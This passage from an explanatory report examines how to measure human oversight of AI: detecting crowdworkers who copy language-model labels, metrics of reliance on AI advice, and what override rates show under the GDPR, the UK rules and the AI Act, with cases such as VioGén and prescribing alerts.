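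This is close to the tests for private information, with another person's answer in place of the outcome.

### Which assumptions held

In the example, the copier's labels are identical to the requester's, but a language model's output varies from run to run, and the worker may use a different model from the requester's. Zhang and colleagues therefore need assumptions about what the requester's labels leave unexplained.

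Under their strong assumptions, once we know the requester's labels, the copiers' labels give almost no further information about the truth or about each other. No way of cheating could then score noticeably higher than honest work.

A weaker assumption is enough to deal with simple cheating, in which a worker answers some questions honestly and copies or guesses the rest. The assumption is that, conditional on the requester's labels, the answers of two honest workers are more closely related than those of two copiers or those of a copier and an honest worker.

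They checked these assumptions on two sets of human labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, people recruited through the platform Prolific rated which of two AI answers was better for each of 10,461 prompts. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each labelled the same items three times.

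The strong assumptions did not hold. Two of the three sets of labels usually remained related after accounting for the third, even when the same language model produced all three.

The weaker assumption mostly held, as long as the requester used the same language model as the copiers. For hatefulness, the measure of how closely two sets of answers were related was 0.165 for two people and 0.029 for two runs of GPT-4. The preference data was an exception, with 0.225 for two people and 0.256 for two runs of GPT-4, so two workers who both copied GPT-4 would have looked slightly more informative than two honest ones.

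### How well it detects copying

Nobody knows which workers in the original data cheated, so Zhang and colleagues replaced some workers with simulated cheaters who copied a language model, guessed at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. Each type made up between 0% and 20% of the workers. The researchers then measured how well different scores separated the cheaters from the original workers using the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. The table gives the average AUCs when the copiers and the requester both used GPT-4.

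| Task | Simple agreement with peers | Correlated agreement without conditioning | Conditioned correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 66% | 84% | 85% |
| Offensive comments | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| Toxic comments | 60% | 89% | 91% |
| Preferences between AI answers | 65% | 70% | 85% |

Subtracting agreement on different questions accounts for most of the improvement on the first three tasks. Conditioning on the language model's labels adds only one or two percentage points to the average on those tasks, but 15 on the preference task. In the worst tenth of the preference simulations, the unconditioned score had an AUC of 43% or lower, so it ranked cheaters above honest workers more often than not. Conditioning raised that 43% cutoff to 77%. The method worked well on this task despite the exception for GPT-4, probably because a copier's randomly chosen peer was usually an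 original worker.

In nearly all the settings, the requester could beat the unconditioned score by labelling half of the questions, and sometimes by labelling only a fifth where people and the language model differed clearly. Older methods for detecting unusual workers also did well when there were few copiers or each used a different language model.

An AUC of 85% is too low to justify accusing anyone of cheating. Some of the original workers scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had harder questions. Others may have been cheating, which would make the method look worse than it is.

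### Copying that it misses

The method depends on guessing which language model people copied. If a worker uses a different model from the requester's, her labels can stay related to other people's answers even after conditioning on the labels from the requester's model, and the score counts this as human effort. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several language models' labels and keeping the lowest result, which helps only if the model the worker used is among them.

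Workers can also beat the method by combining their own judgment with the language model's. Suppose a worker reads each comment and flags it if either she or the model would. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which two workers who do this score higher than two honest ones (0.64 versus 0.56 with one choice of numbers). The researchers consider this kind of cheating unrealistic on crowdsourcing platforms because it takes more work than answering honestly. But a doctor might have good reasons to combine her own opinion with a chatbot's. Her answers would then contain real information without being independent, and the score can't distinguish information from independence.

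Workers who copy from each other would do well too, since the language model's labels don't explain why they agree.

A low score doesn't prove copying either. The like-minded reviewer from the first section, who works alone but reaches the same answers as the model, would score 0, as the copier does. People can also score high because they share a misconception that the language model lacks, so a high score doesn't prove accuracy. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for tasks where human judgement is the standard, and they warn that it could reward shared errors on tasks where language models are much better than people.

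The score would also miss some of the most valuable human contributions. The informed reviewer correctly discharged a patient because he told her about his long-standing kidney disease. A colleague who read only the chart would not have known about the disease, so their answers would have differed, and the reviewer would have received no credit for asking.

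## How can one tell whether the model's advice changed the human's judgement?

A model's recommendation changed a doctor's decision if the doctor would have decided differently without it. A hospital that shows a doctor the recommendation can't see what the doctor would have decided without it. Statisticians call this unseen decision a counterfactual. Researchers have to estimate it, because the same doctor can't decide about the same patient for the first time both with and without the advice.

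Whether advice changed a decision can depend on whether we compare it with no advice or with different advice. Suppose a doctor would admit a patient without advice, and the model recommends admission, so she admits him. Compared with no advice, the recommendation changed nothing. But if she would have sent him home had the model recommended discharge, her decision still depended on which recommendation the model gave. A hospital deciding whether to use a model should compare the decisions doctors make with and without its advice. If the hospital worries that the model might develop a fault, it should also find out how doctors' decisions change when the advice changes.

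### Two reviewers with the same final decisions

Suppose two reviewers each decide 1,000 yes-or-no cases with help from a model that is correct on 900 of them. Each reviewer's final decisions differ from the model's answers on 50 cases, so both have an override rate of 5%. Before seeing the model's advice, Reviewer A disagreed with it on those 50 cases only, and she never switched. Reviewer B disagreed with it on 300 cases before seeing its advice, then switched to its answer on 250 of them.

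Suppose also that their final decisions are identical in every case, even though the advice changed none of A's answers and a quarter of B's. Any analysis of those decisions, even with complete data on outcomes, would then give the same result for both reviewers, including measures of accuracy and tests for private information.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that differ from the model's | 50 | 300 |
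| Of these, the model is right | 10 | 200 |
| Switches to the model when the model is right | 0 | 190 |
| Switches to the model when the model is wrong | 0 | 60 |
| Final answers that differ from the model's | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 93% | 80% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 93% | 93% |

Advice can change fewer answers when the reviewer already agrees with the model. On a yes-or-no question, a recommendation that matches her first answer can't move her towards the model, so the advice could have moved at most 5% of A's answers and 30% of B's in that direction. Matching advice may still make either reviewer more confident or lead her to stop thinking sooner. A's independence is also hard to judge, because she faced opposing advice only 50 times. Someone who gives in to such advice 6% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of never switching in 50 cases.

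### Measures of reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accept AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The experiments used several measures:

- The **agreement fraction** is the share of final answers that match the model's, or one minus the override rate. It is 95% for both reviewers. Eight of the 22 experiments used it.
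- The **switch fraction** is the share of first disagreements in which the person changes to the model's answer. It is 0% for A and 83% for B. Seven or eight experiments used it (the review's text and table differ).
- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switches, out of those where she was wrong at first and the model was right. It is 0% for A and 95% for B. Ten experiments used it.
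- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which she keeps her answer, out of those where she was right at first and the model was wrong. It is 100% for A and 40% for B. Nine experiments used it.

The review left out experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these simple measures are probably more common in the field as a whole than in the review.

The agreement fraction doesn't distinguish the two reviewers. The switch fraction does, but it counts B's 190 good switches and 60 bad ones the same way. The two ratios, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, distinguish good switches from bad, but neither is informative alone. Someone who always switches gets 100% for the first and 0% for the second, and someone who never switches gets the reverse. Someone who decides by coin toss gets about 50% for both. The ratios can also rest on very few cases,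 as with A's 0% for relative AI reliance, which comes from only ten.

Thirteen of the experiments reported "over-reliance", which often means any case where the person's final answer matches a wrong answer from the model. By that definition, A and B each over-relied on the model 60 times. B started with the right answer in all 60 cases and switched to the model's wrong one. A made her 60 mistakes before she saw any advice, so the model can't have caused them.

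For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first puts a risk at 40%, the model says 80%, and she settles on 50%, the weight is 10/40, or 0.25. The formula divides by zero if her first estimate equals the advice, and the weight is unstable when the two are close. If she starts at 78% for another patient, hears 80% and ends at 82%, the weight is 2, although she moved only four points. The average over these two patients is 1.125, which suggests that she moves past the model's advice.

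Giving more influence to cases with larger gaps avoids this. For each patient, one can multiply her change by the distance to the advice, then add up these products and divide by the sum of the squared distances. For the same two patients, this gives 408/1,604, or about 0.25. But cases in which she already agreed with the model still don't affect the result, so the weight doesn't show how many of her decisions the advice could have changed. Only one of the 22 experiments used the weight of advice.

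### Recording a first judgement

All these measures except the agreement fraction and the simple count of over-reliance need the person's initial answer, given before they saw the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments recorded one. An initial answer shows who changed which answer, but it doesn't prove that the advice caused the change, because people also change their minds when they look again.

As an extreme example, suppose a doctor admits 90% of a group of similar patients, more or less at random, and the model recommends admission for all of them. At first she disagrees with the model about 100 of 1,000 patients. If she then forgot her answers, ignored the advice and judged everyone afresh, she would admit 90 of those 100. Her switch fraction would be 90%, although the advice had no effect. She would also move away from the model on 90 of the 900 patients about whom they had agreed, but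 the switch fraction doesn't count those.

In practice people remember what they answered a minute ago, so the error is much smaller. It would help to count the switches towards the model's answer and subtract the switches away from it. A better check is to have some people judge the cases twice without advice and see how often they change their answers.

Asking people for a first answer may also change how they treat the advice, because it may make them think harder and it gives them a position to defend. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes an earlier experiment on three ways of making people think before they accept advice, including having them decide first. These methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations of the advice did. An experimenter who records first judgements may therefore find less influence than the same advice would have in a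 hospital that shows it from the start.

The effect of a model's advice isn't always visible in accuracy. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether offenders would be rearrested. Some saw an algorithm's prediction from the start, while others made their own first and could revise it after seeing the algorithm's. There was no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

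### Control groups, random advice and planted errors

A researcher can give the same cases to a control group that gets no advice, instead of asking each person for a first answer. If 60% of the control group disagrees with the model about a case but only 45% of the advised group does, disagreement is a quarter lower in the advised group. If people were randomly assigned to the groups, this is good evidence that the advice caused the difference. But the comparison shows only the net effect across the group, not which people changed their minds. If the advice moves ten people towards the model's answer and ten others away from it, the net effect is zero.

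Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used this calculation for four of the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, and the uptake figures for those four are rough. The calculation can be very imprecise for a single case. In one dataset, only five people judged each hotel review without advice, so one person's answer changed the disagreement rate by 20 percentage points. When people appeared to move away from the advice, Berger and colleagues counted the uptake as zero, which tends to make the average too high. They also counted it as zero when the calculation gave more than 100%, or when the whole control group already agreed with the model, which tends to make the average too low.

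Another approach is to decide at random, case by case, whether each person sees the advice. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed people 80 photographs from wildlife cameras and asked whether each contained an animal. An AI system had deferred all of them to a human because its predictions were uncertain. For each photograph, participants saw at random the AI's prediction, a message that the AI had deferred, both, or neither. They did significantly better when they saw only the message.

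Because each person worked under all four conditions, differences in skill between people can't explain this. However, the advice was unusually poor because the researchers chose the photographs so that half of the AI's predictions were wrong. The same people might have benefited from the predictions of an AI that was usually right.

One can also randomise the content of the advice. If 80% of doctors admit a patient when advised to admit, and 50% admit the same patient when advised to discharge, the content of the advice determines the decision of about 30% of them, assuming that nobody does the opposite of the advice. This directly tests whether different advice would have led to a different decision. It requires invented patients or old records, since nobody should give doctors deliberately false advice about someone they are treating.

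In a limited version of this experiment, the researcher includes some cases in which the advice is known to be wrong and counts how often people accept it. The count helps check whether a supervisor would catch a particular fault. Measuring influence also requires a comparison with people who judged the same cases without advice, because some would have made the same mistake anyway. People who notice a planted error may also trust the model less afterwards, and people who expect such tests may be more careful than usual.

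### Following advice too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person's final decision is the AI's, given that the person's first answer was different. For yes-or-no questions, this is the switch fraction. They then compare people with an ideal decision maker like the one used earlier to value information. This one sees what the person sees and can only choose between the person's first answer and the AI's.

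For example, suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 X-rays, of which 60 are sharp and 40 are blurred. The model is right about 45 of the sharp ones and 10 of the blurred ones, and the doctor is right about the rest. Always following the model gives 55 right answers, and always following the doctor gives 45. The ideal decision maker follows the model on sharp images and the doctor on blurred ones, and gets 75 right. Choosing case by case can therefore add at most 20 right answers compared with always following the model.

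| When the doctor follows the model | Reliance level | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On all the sharp images only | 60% | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| On a random 60 images | 60% | 51 | 0 | 1.2 |
| On all the sharp images and half the blurred ones | 80% | 65 | 0.5 | 0 |
| On a random 80 images | 80% | 53 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Reliance loss is what even the ideal decision maker would lose if she had to follow the model as often as this person does. Discrimination loss is the rest of the loss, which comes from following the model in the wrong cases. Both are fractions of the possible gain of 20. A discrimination loss above 1 in the second row means the doctor did worse than if she had always followed the model.

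The doctor in the second row follows the model exactly as often as she should, yet she makes more mistakes than the doctor in the third row, who follows it too often. The doctor in the second row can't tell good advice from bad, and encouraging her to trust the model more or less wouldn't address that.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations of the AI's answers had made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and Bansal's team suspected that people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on.

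In a second experiment, about fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal decision maker gained little from consulting them. People therefore had almost nothing to gain by relying on the AI less than fully.

As before, researchers have to estimate the ideal from data, which is hard when almost every case is different. Guo and colleagues' main calculation assumes the ideal decision maker could have predicted the observed outcomes, so it sets the standard too high and overstates how much people lost. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated it with similar cases grouped together, which sets the standard too low.

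### When the answer key changes

Measures of good and bad reliance require knowing when the model was right. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much this matters. They had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI and once without, four weeks apart. In the AI session, students recorded their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The X-rays came from a public database, and the researchers chose them so that the AI made 15 errors according to the database's labels.

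The students' first diagnoses in the AI session were right 60.4% of the time, the same as in the session without AI. So there was no sign that they tried less hard because they expected help, and the first diagnosis was a reasonable stand-in for one made without advice. After seeing the AI's answer, they were right 65.3% of the time.

A panel of one radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images without seeing the original labels. They judged 23 of the 50 to be unclear and changed the answer for five of the others.

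| Answer key | Images | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | All 50 | 184 | 59 |
| Original labels | The 27 clear ones | 68 | 33 |
| Panel | The 27 clear ones | 61 | 40 |

The last two rows describe the same 101 changes of mind after the advice. The choice of answer key affects only whether each change counts as an improvement. Most of the benefit under the original labels came from the unclear images. On those images, the AI, which was trained on labels from the same database, led students towards the database's answer.

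Measured over-reliance also fell, from 15.6% of decisions to 7.8%, although the students' decisions were the same. Leaving out the unclear images lowered it to 11.4%, and the new labels accounted for the rest of the drop. On three of the relabelled images, 101 cases of agreeing with the AI stopped counting as over-reliance, while on the other two, 51 cases began to count.

Even these figures greatly overstate the AI's influence, because Baltay and colleagues count every final answer that matches a wrong AI answer as over-reliance. Under the original labels, about 398 of 2,550 decisions met that definition. Students changed a right answer to a wrong one only 59 times, so in at least 339 of the 398 cases, about 85%, they had already chosen the same wrong answer before seeing the AI's. Under the panel's labels, the same was true of at least 67 of about 107 cases.

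The study suggests that a reliance score can change a lot between two expert answer keys. It doesn't establish that the panel was right. The panel's members often disagreed with each other, and on average they rated the disease as more severe than the original graders did, so they may just have had a lower threshold for calling it severe.

### Advice compared with independent judgements

A hospital could avoid the problem by not showing doctors the advice. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI assess each case separately. If they agree, their answer is final, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

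The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 existing judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. They compared the simulation's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice on the same cases. The separate judgements did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a combined estimate of 4.5 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3).

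They also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons in which the AI explained its advice. Two others were about even. The advice did better in the remaining three, which all came from the experiment with fake hotel reviews. People working alone in that experiment were right only 51% of the time, so a second person couldn't settle a disagreement well.

The advantage came from how disagreements ended. People's first answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases.

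| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advised people who switched to the AI's answer | 34% | 20% |
| Second people who independently gave the AI's answer | 71% | 53% |

Advised people rejected most of both the good and the bad advice. Since the AI was right in most disagreements, rejecting its advice so often made them less accurate. Overconfidence may be part of the reason. In an experiment with 249 people solving logic problems, He and colleagues found that those who overestimated their own performance relied less on the AI's advice. A low switch fraction can therefore come from people who wrongly believe they know better than the AI.

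The paper gives a simple formula for each arrangement. Let h be the accuracy of people and m that of the AI, and let R and W be the shares of right and wrong advice that people accept after disagreeing. If errors are unrelated:

accuracy with advice = hm + h(1 − m)(1 − W) + (1 − h)mR

accuracy with separate judgements = hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

Suppose that people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and that people accept advice at the rates in the table. With advice, people would be right 75% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. Separate judgements would give 83%. To reach 83% with advice, people would have to accept 64% of the correct advice without accepting any more of the wrong advice. The real gains were smaller than in this example, partly because people and the AI tended to find the same cases difficult, which is also why the second person so often repeated the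 AI's mistakes.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to advice, because the confirmation tree uses an extra person in 22% to 49% of cases. Some of the improvement may come from another human opinion rather than from hiding the AI's. One could test this by also giving advised people a colleague to settle their disagreements with the AI. The results also come from recombining old answers, whereas a real second person would know that the first person and the AI had disagreed, and might judge differently.

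Separate judgements have a clear advantage for measuring influence, whatever their accuracy, because every case comes with a human answer that the AI's advice on that case can't have affected.

### When the first answer already reflects the model

A person's judgement before seeing the model's advice on a case may still be strongly influenced by its advice on earlier cases. Suppose Reviewer B works with the model for two years and gradually comes to judge cases as it does. She now disagrees with it on only 50 of 1,000 cases before seeing its advice, and she never changes her judgement afterwards. Her record is the same as Reviewer A's, and every measure based on first judgements would show no influence from the model.

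Whether this is bad depends on what she absorbed. She may have learned from the model to recognise a disease she used to miss, or she may have picked up its mistakes. Even short use can have lasting effects. In the experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues described earlier, people's confidence stayed closer to the AI's after they stopped working with it.

If the hospital has records from before it introduced the model, they provide a better baseline. It could also use judgements from staff who have never used the model, although those staff may differ in training and experience. Another option is to withdraw the model from randomly chosen departments for a while. This would show how well people manage without it now, but not how well they would have managed if they had never used it.

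There is some evidence that people's skills can fade after they start working with AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period could explain some of the drop. If AI did cause the drop, using doctors' unassisted judgement from the later period as the baseline would make the AI look more helpful than it was.

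Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proposes an index that keeps the starting point fixed:

index = what the person could achieve alone at the start − what she can expect to achieve now, given the advice

The index has three parts. The first is the damage that past advice has done to the person's situation. The second is her exposure, the difference between the value she could achieve alone from here and the value she could still guarantee if the advice became as bad as possible. The third, which the index subtracts, is a credit for advice that is better than this worst case. Value is judged by her own original goals and added up over the future.

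Suppose a person would earn one point a day acting alone, but now follows the advice 30% of the time, and the worst advice would earn nothing. She can guarantee only 0.7 points a day, so her exposure is 0.3. If the advice is as good as her own judgement, the credit is also 0.3 and the index is zero. The index can therefore be zero even when the advice has a lot of influence, so measuring how dependent a person has become requires looking at the exposure separately.

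In Oberman's theory, the share of behaviour that follows the advice, ε, can grow with use:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how much a message increases reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.01 for every message and δ is zero, someone who starts with no reliance will follow the advice 63% of the time after 100 messages. A test at the start would find no influence, and a test of any one exchange would find very little change.

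The work is purely theoretical. Estimating the index for a real person would be hard, because someone would have to know her goals and predict what she would have achieved without the advice. The theory also covers only simple compliance. If a driver hears directions, infers that there is traffic ahead and chooses a third route, the advice has influenced her in a way that ε leaves out.

Oberman also acknowledges that the index does not account for skills lost through disuse. A driver who has followed spoken directions for years may no longer be able to find her way without them. The index would still assume that, whenever she ignores the directions, she navigates as well as she did on the first day.

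## What do override rates show about human oversight?

The experiments in the previous section take planning, and most organisations don't run them, but they usually have a log of recommendations and final decisions. From this they can calculate the override rate. A very low rate looks like a sign that nobody is really checking the model. Whether someone is checking matters legally, because some laws treat a decision differently if a person took a real part in it.

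### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) lists contract, legal obligation and consent as the three exceptions. Article 22 doesn't apply if a human takes a real part in the decision, so companies have a strong incentive to claim that one does.

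In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 for Uber for breaking the rule. Uber's software had automatically blocked drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority found no meaningful human involvement in these decisions, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that there is no final court decision yet.

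Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even when a human makes the final decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice relied on this finding, which is close to an override rate.

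The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. New Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes them as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The safeguards include the right to contest a decision. A decision counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". An organisation can therefore either involve a human meaningfully or provide the safeguards.

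Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect that July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

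None of these provisions sets an override rate that a reviewer should reach.

### What the UK regulator expects of reviewers

In *Automated Decision Making* (2019), a post for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, Binns and Gallo wrote that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation and need the authority and competence to go against it. A law firm's summary, Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), adds that organisations should monitor for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Those reviewers' decisions may count as solely automated. Under this test, frequent agreement is a reason to look for evidence of real review, and is acceptable if the reviewer can provide that evidence.

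The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 is more detailed. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

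These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. Organisations should also record how the human was involved. The law firm Slaughter and May thinks the draft puts more emphasis than before on the reviewer's capacity to do the job. The criteria describe what the reviewer can do and what she does, and none of them measures how often she disagrees with the model.

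The ICO's guidance on automated decisions was still not final in mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO's *Technology* page lists publication for winter 2026. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still describes the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code will probably not take effect until 2027.

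Along with the draft, the ICO published findings on recruitment from its work with more than 30 employers (the figure is from A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*). Most of these employers believed their tools only supported human decisions. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the findings, reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

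An overall override rate could easily fail to show that someone accepts one type of recommendation without review. Suppose a tool recommends interviewing 100 of 1,000 applicants and rejecting the other 900. One manager reviews the 100, turns down 40 of them, and rejects the 900 without opening their applications. Another manager reads all 1,000 applications, turns down 20 of the recommended candidates, and interviews 20 whom the tool would have rejected. Both have an override rate of 4%. Calculating the rate separately for each type of recommendation would show that the first manager never overrode a rejection.

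Asking organisations about their practices may not reveal the problem either. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. The employers in the recruitment study would probably also have said that they check outputs.

EPIC, an American privacy organisation, worries that the rules leave a large loophole for people who act solely on a system's conclusion. The ICO's test, as written, already covers them because rubber-stamping doesn't count as meaningful involvement, but applying the test requires someone to find out what the reviewer did.

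The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, and effective oversight as oversight that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The paper doesn't offer a legal interpretation, but its definitions would lead to different verdicts from the ICO's. A careful reviewer who studies every case but never finds a mistake could pass the ICO's test without improving any decision. A reviewer who overrides often and usually wrongly wouldn't meet the Supervisor's definition, however active she was.

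### How many overrides to expect

The right number of overrides depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a model makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and is right 99% of the time. It makes 100 mistakes, so a perfect reviewer would override it 100 times, a rate of just 1%.

Two further figures describe the quality of the overrides:

- share of overrides that are right = right overrides / all overrides
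- share of model errors caught = right overrides / all model errors

The table compares five reviewers of the same 10,000 cases.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Right overrides | Share of overrides that are right | Share of model errors caught | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 99.0% |
| Perfect | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Overrides 1% at random | 100 | 1 | 1% | 1% | 98.0% |
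| Overrides 10% at random | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 10% | 89.2% |
| Skilled but fallible | 278 | 80 | 29% | 80% | 97.8% |

If a model is right in 99% of 10,000 cases, a perfect reviewer overrides only its 100 errors. Someone who overrides 10% of cases at random has ten times that override rate, but only about 10 of her 1,000 overrides correct a mistake. The other 990 or so replace a right answer with a wrong one, which reduces accuracy to about 89%.

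The last reviewer is more realistic. She recognises 80% of the model's mistakes and wrongly objects to 2% of its correct answers. The model gives 9,900 correct answers, so she introduces 198 mistakes. That is more than she fixes, so accuracy would be higher if she accepted everything.

For yes-or-no decisions:

final accuracy = model's accuracy + override rate × (2 × share of overrides that are right − 1)

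Overriding therefore improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. The share needed for overriding to be worthwhile is different when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If the 80 mistakes she caught would each have killed someone, and the 198 she introduced each led only to an hour of extra checks, her overrides did more good than harm even though they lowered accuracy.

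Although the override rate can't measure quality, it does limit how good the overrides can be:

share of model errors caught ≤ override rate / model's error rate

Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time. A reviewer who overrides 1% of its decisions can't have caught more than 5% of the errors, even if every override was right. If the model were wrong only 1% of the time, a reviewer with the same override rate could have caught every error. So a low override rate is good evidence of poor oversight only if there is evidence that the model is often wrong.

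### Two low rates

Spain's police used a system called VioGén to assess women who reported violence by a partner or former partner. It placed each woman at one of five risk levels, which determined how much protection the police offered. Officers could raise the level but not lower it. In *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), the research organisation Eticas reported that officers kept the level VioGén assigned in 95% of cases. Eticas had no access to the system and worked from public documents and interviews.

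Some of the accepted scores had terrible consequences. In 2024 Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré of the *New York Times* described a judicial review of 98 women who were killed after the system had assessed them. The system had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. These cases show that the scores could be badly wrong, but not how many of the mistakes officers could have recognised. The system rated most women at these levels, and very few of them were killed. Raising the risk level for a random 5% of women would have helped only a few of the victims. Judging the officers would require knowing what they had learned about each woman that the questionnaire didn't cover, and whether the 5% of women whose scores they raised were in more danger than the rest.

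The override rate was even lower in Poland. From 2014, job centres there used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Counsellors could change the profile. Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues at the Panoptykon Foundation, a civil liberties organisation, studied the system, and the reported override rate was 0.58%. If the profile was wrong for 5% of people, counsellors can't have corrected more than about 12% of the mistakes. Nobody had measured the error rate, but it would be surprising if a short questionnaire misclassified fewer than one person in 100.

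The researchers reported that counsellors lacked time, feared repercussions from their supervisors, and believed that the computer was objective. These explanations are better evidence of weak oversight than the 0.58% rate alone. But the rate may miss some of the counsellors' influence, because a counsellor who enters slightly different answers to get the profile she wants is logged as agreeing with the system. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for it.

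### Alerts that doctors usually dismiss

Prescribing software warns doctors about possible problems, such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of medicines. Doctors override these alerts far more often than Spanish police or Polish counsellors overrode their systems. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Karen Nanji and colleagues, 2014) studied about 2 million medication orders, which triggered 157,483 alerts. Doctors overrode 52.6% of the alerts.

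The researchers then examined a sample of the overrides and found that about half were appropriate, but the share varied greatly with the type of alert.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode the allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were usually right to dismiss the allergy alerts, many of which presumably concerned old or minor reactions, and usually wrong to dismiss the kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at the rates would have no reason to treat the two differently, even though it might be reasonable to switch off some of the allergy alerts and a mistake to do the same with the kidney alerts.

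The high overall rate also depends on counting only orders that triggered an alert. If we treat the absence of an alert as a recommendation to go ahead, the doctors overrode the software on only about 4% of all orders. A comparison between clinical alerts and a system like VioGén, which gave a recommendation in every case, requires the same denominator for both rates.

### When overrides are right

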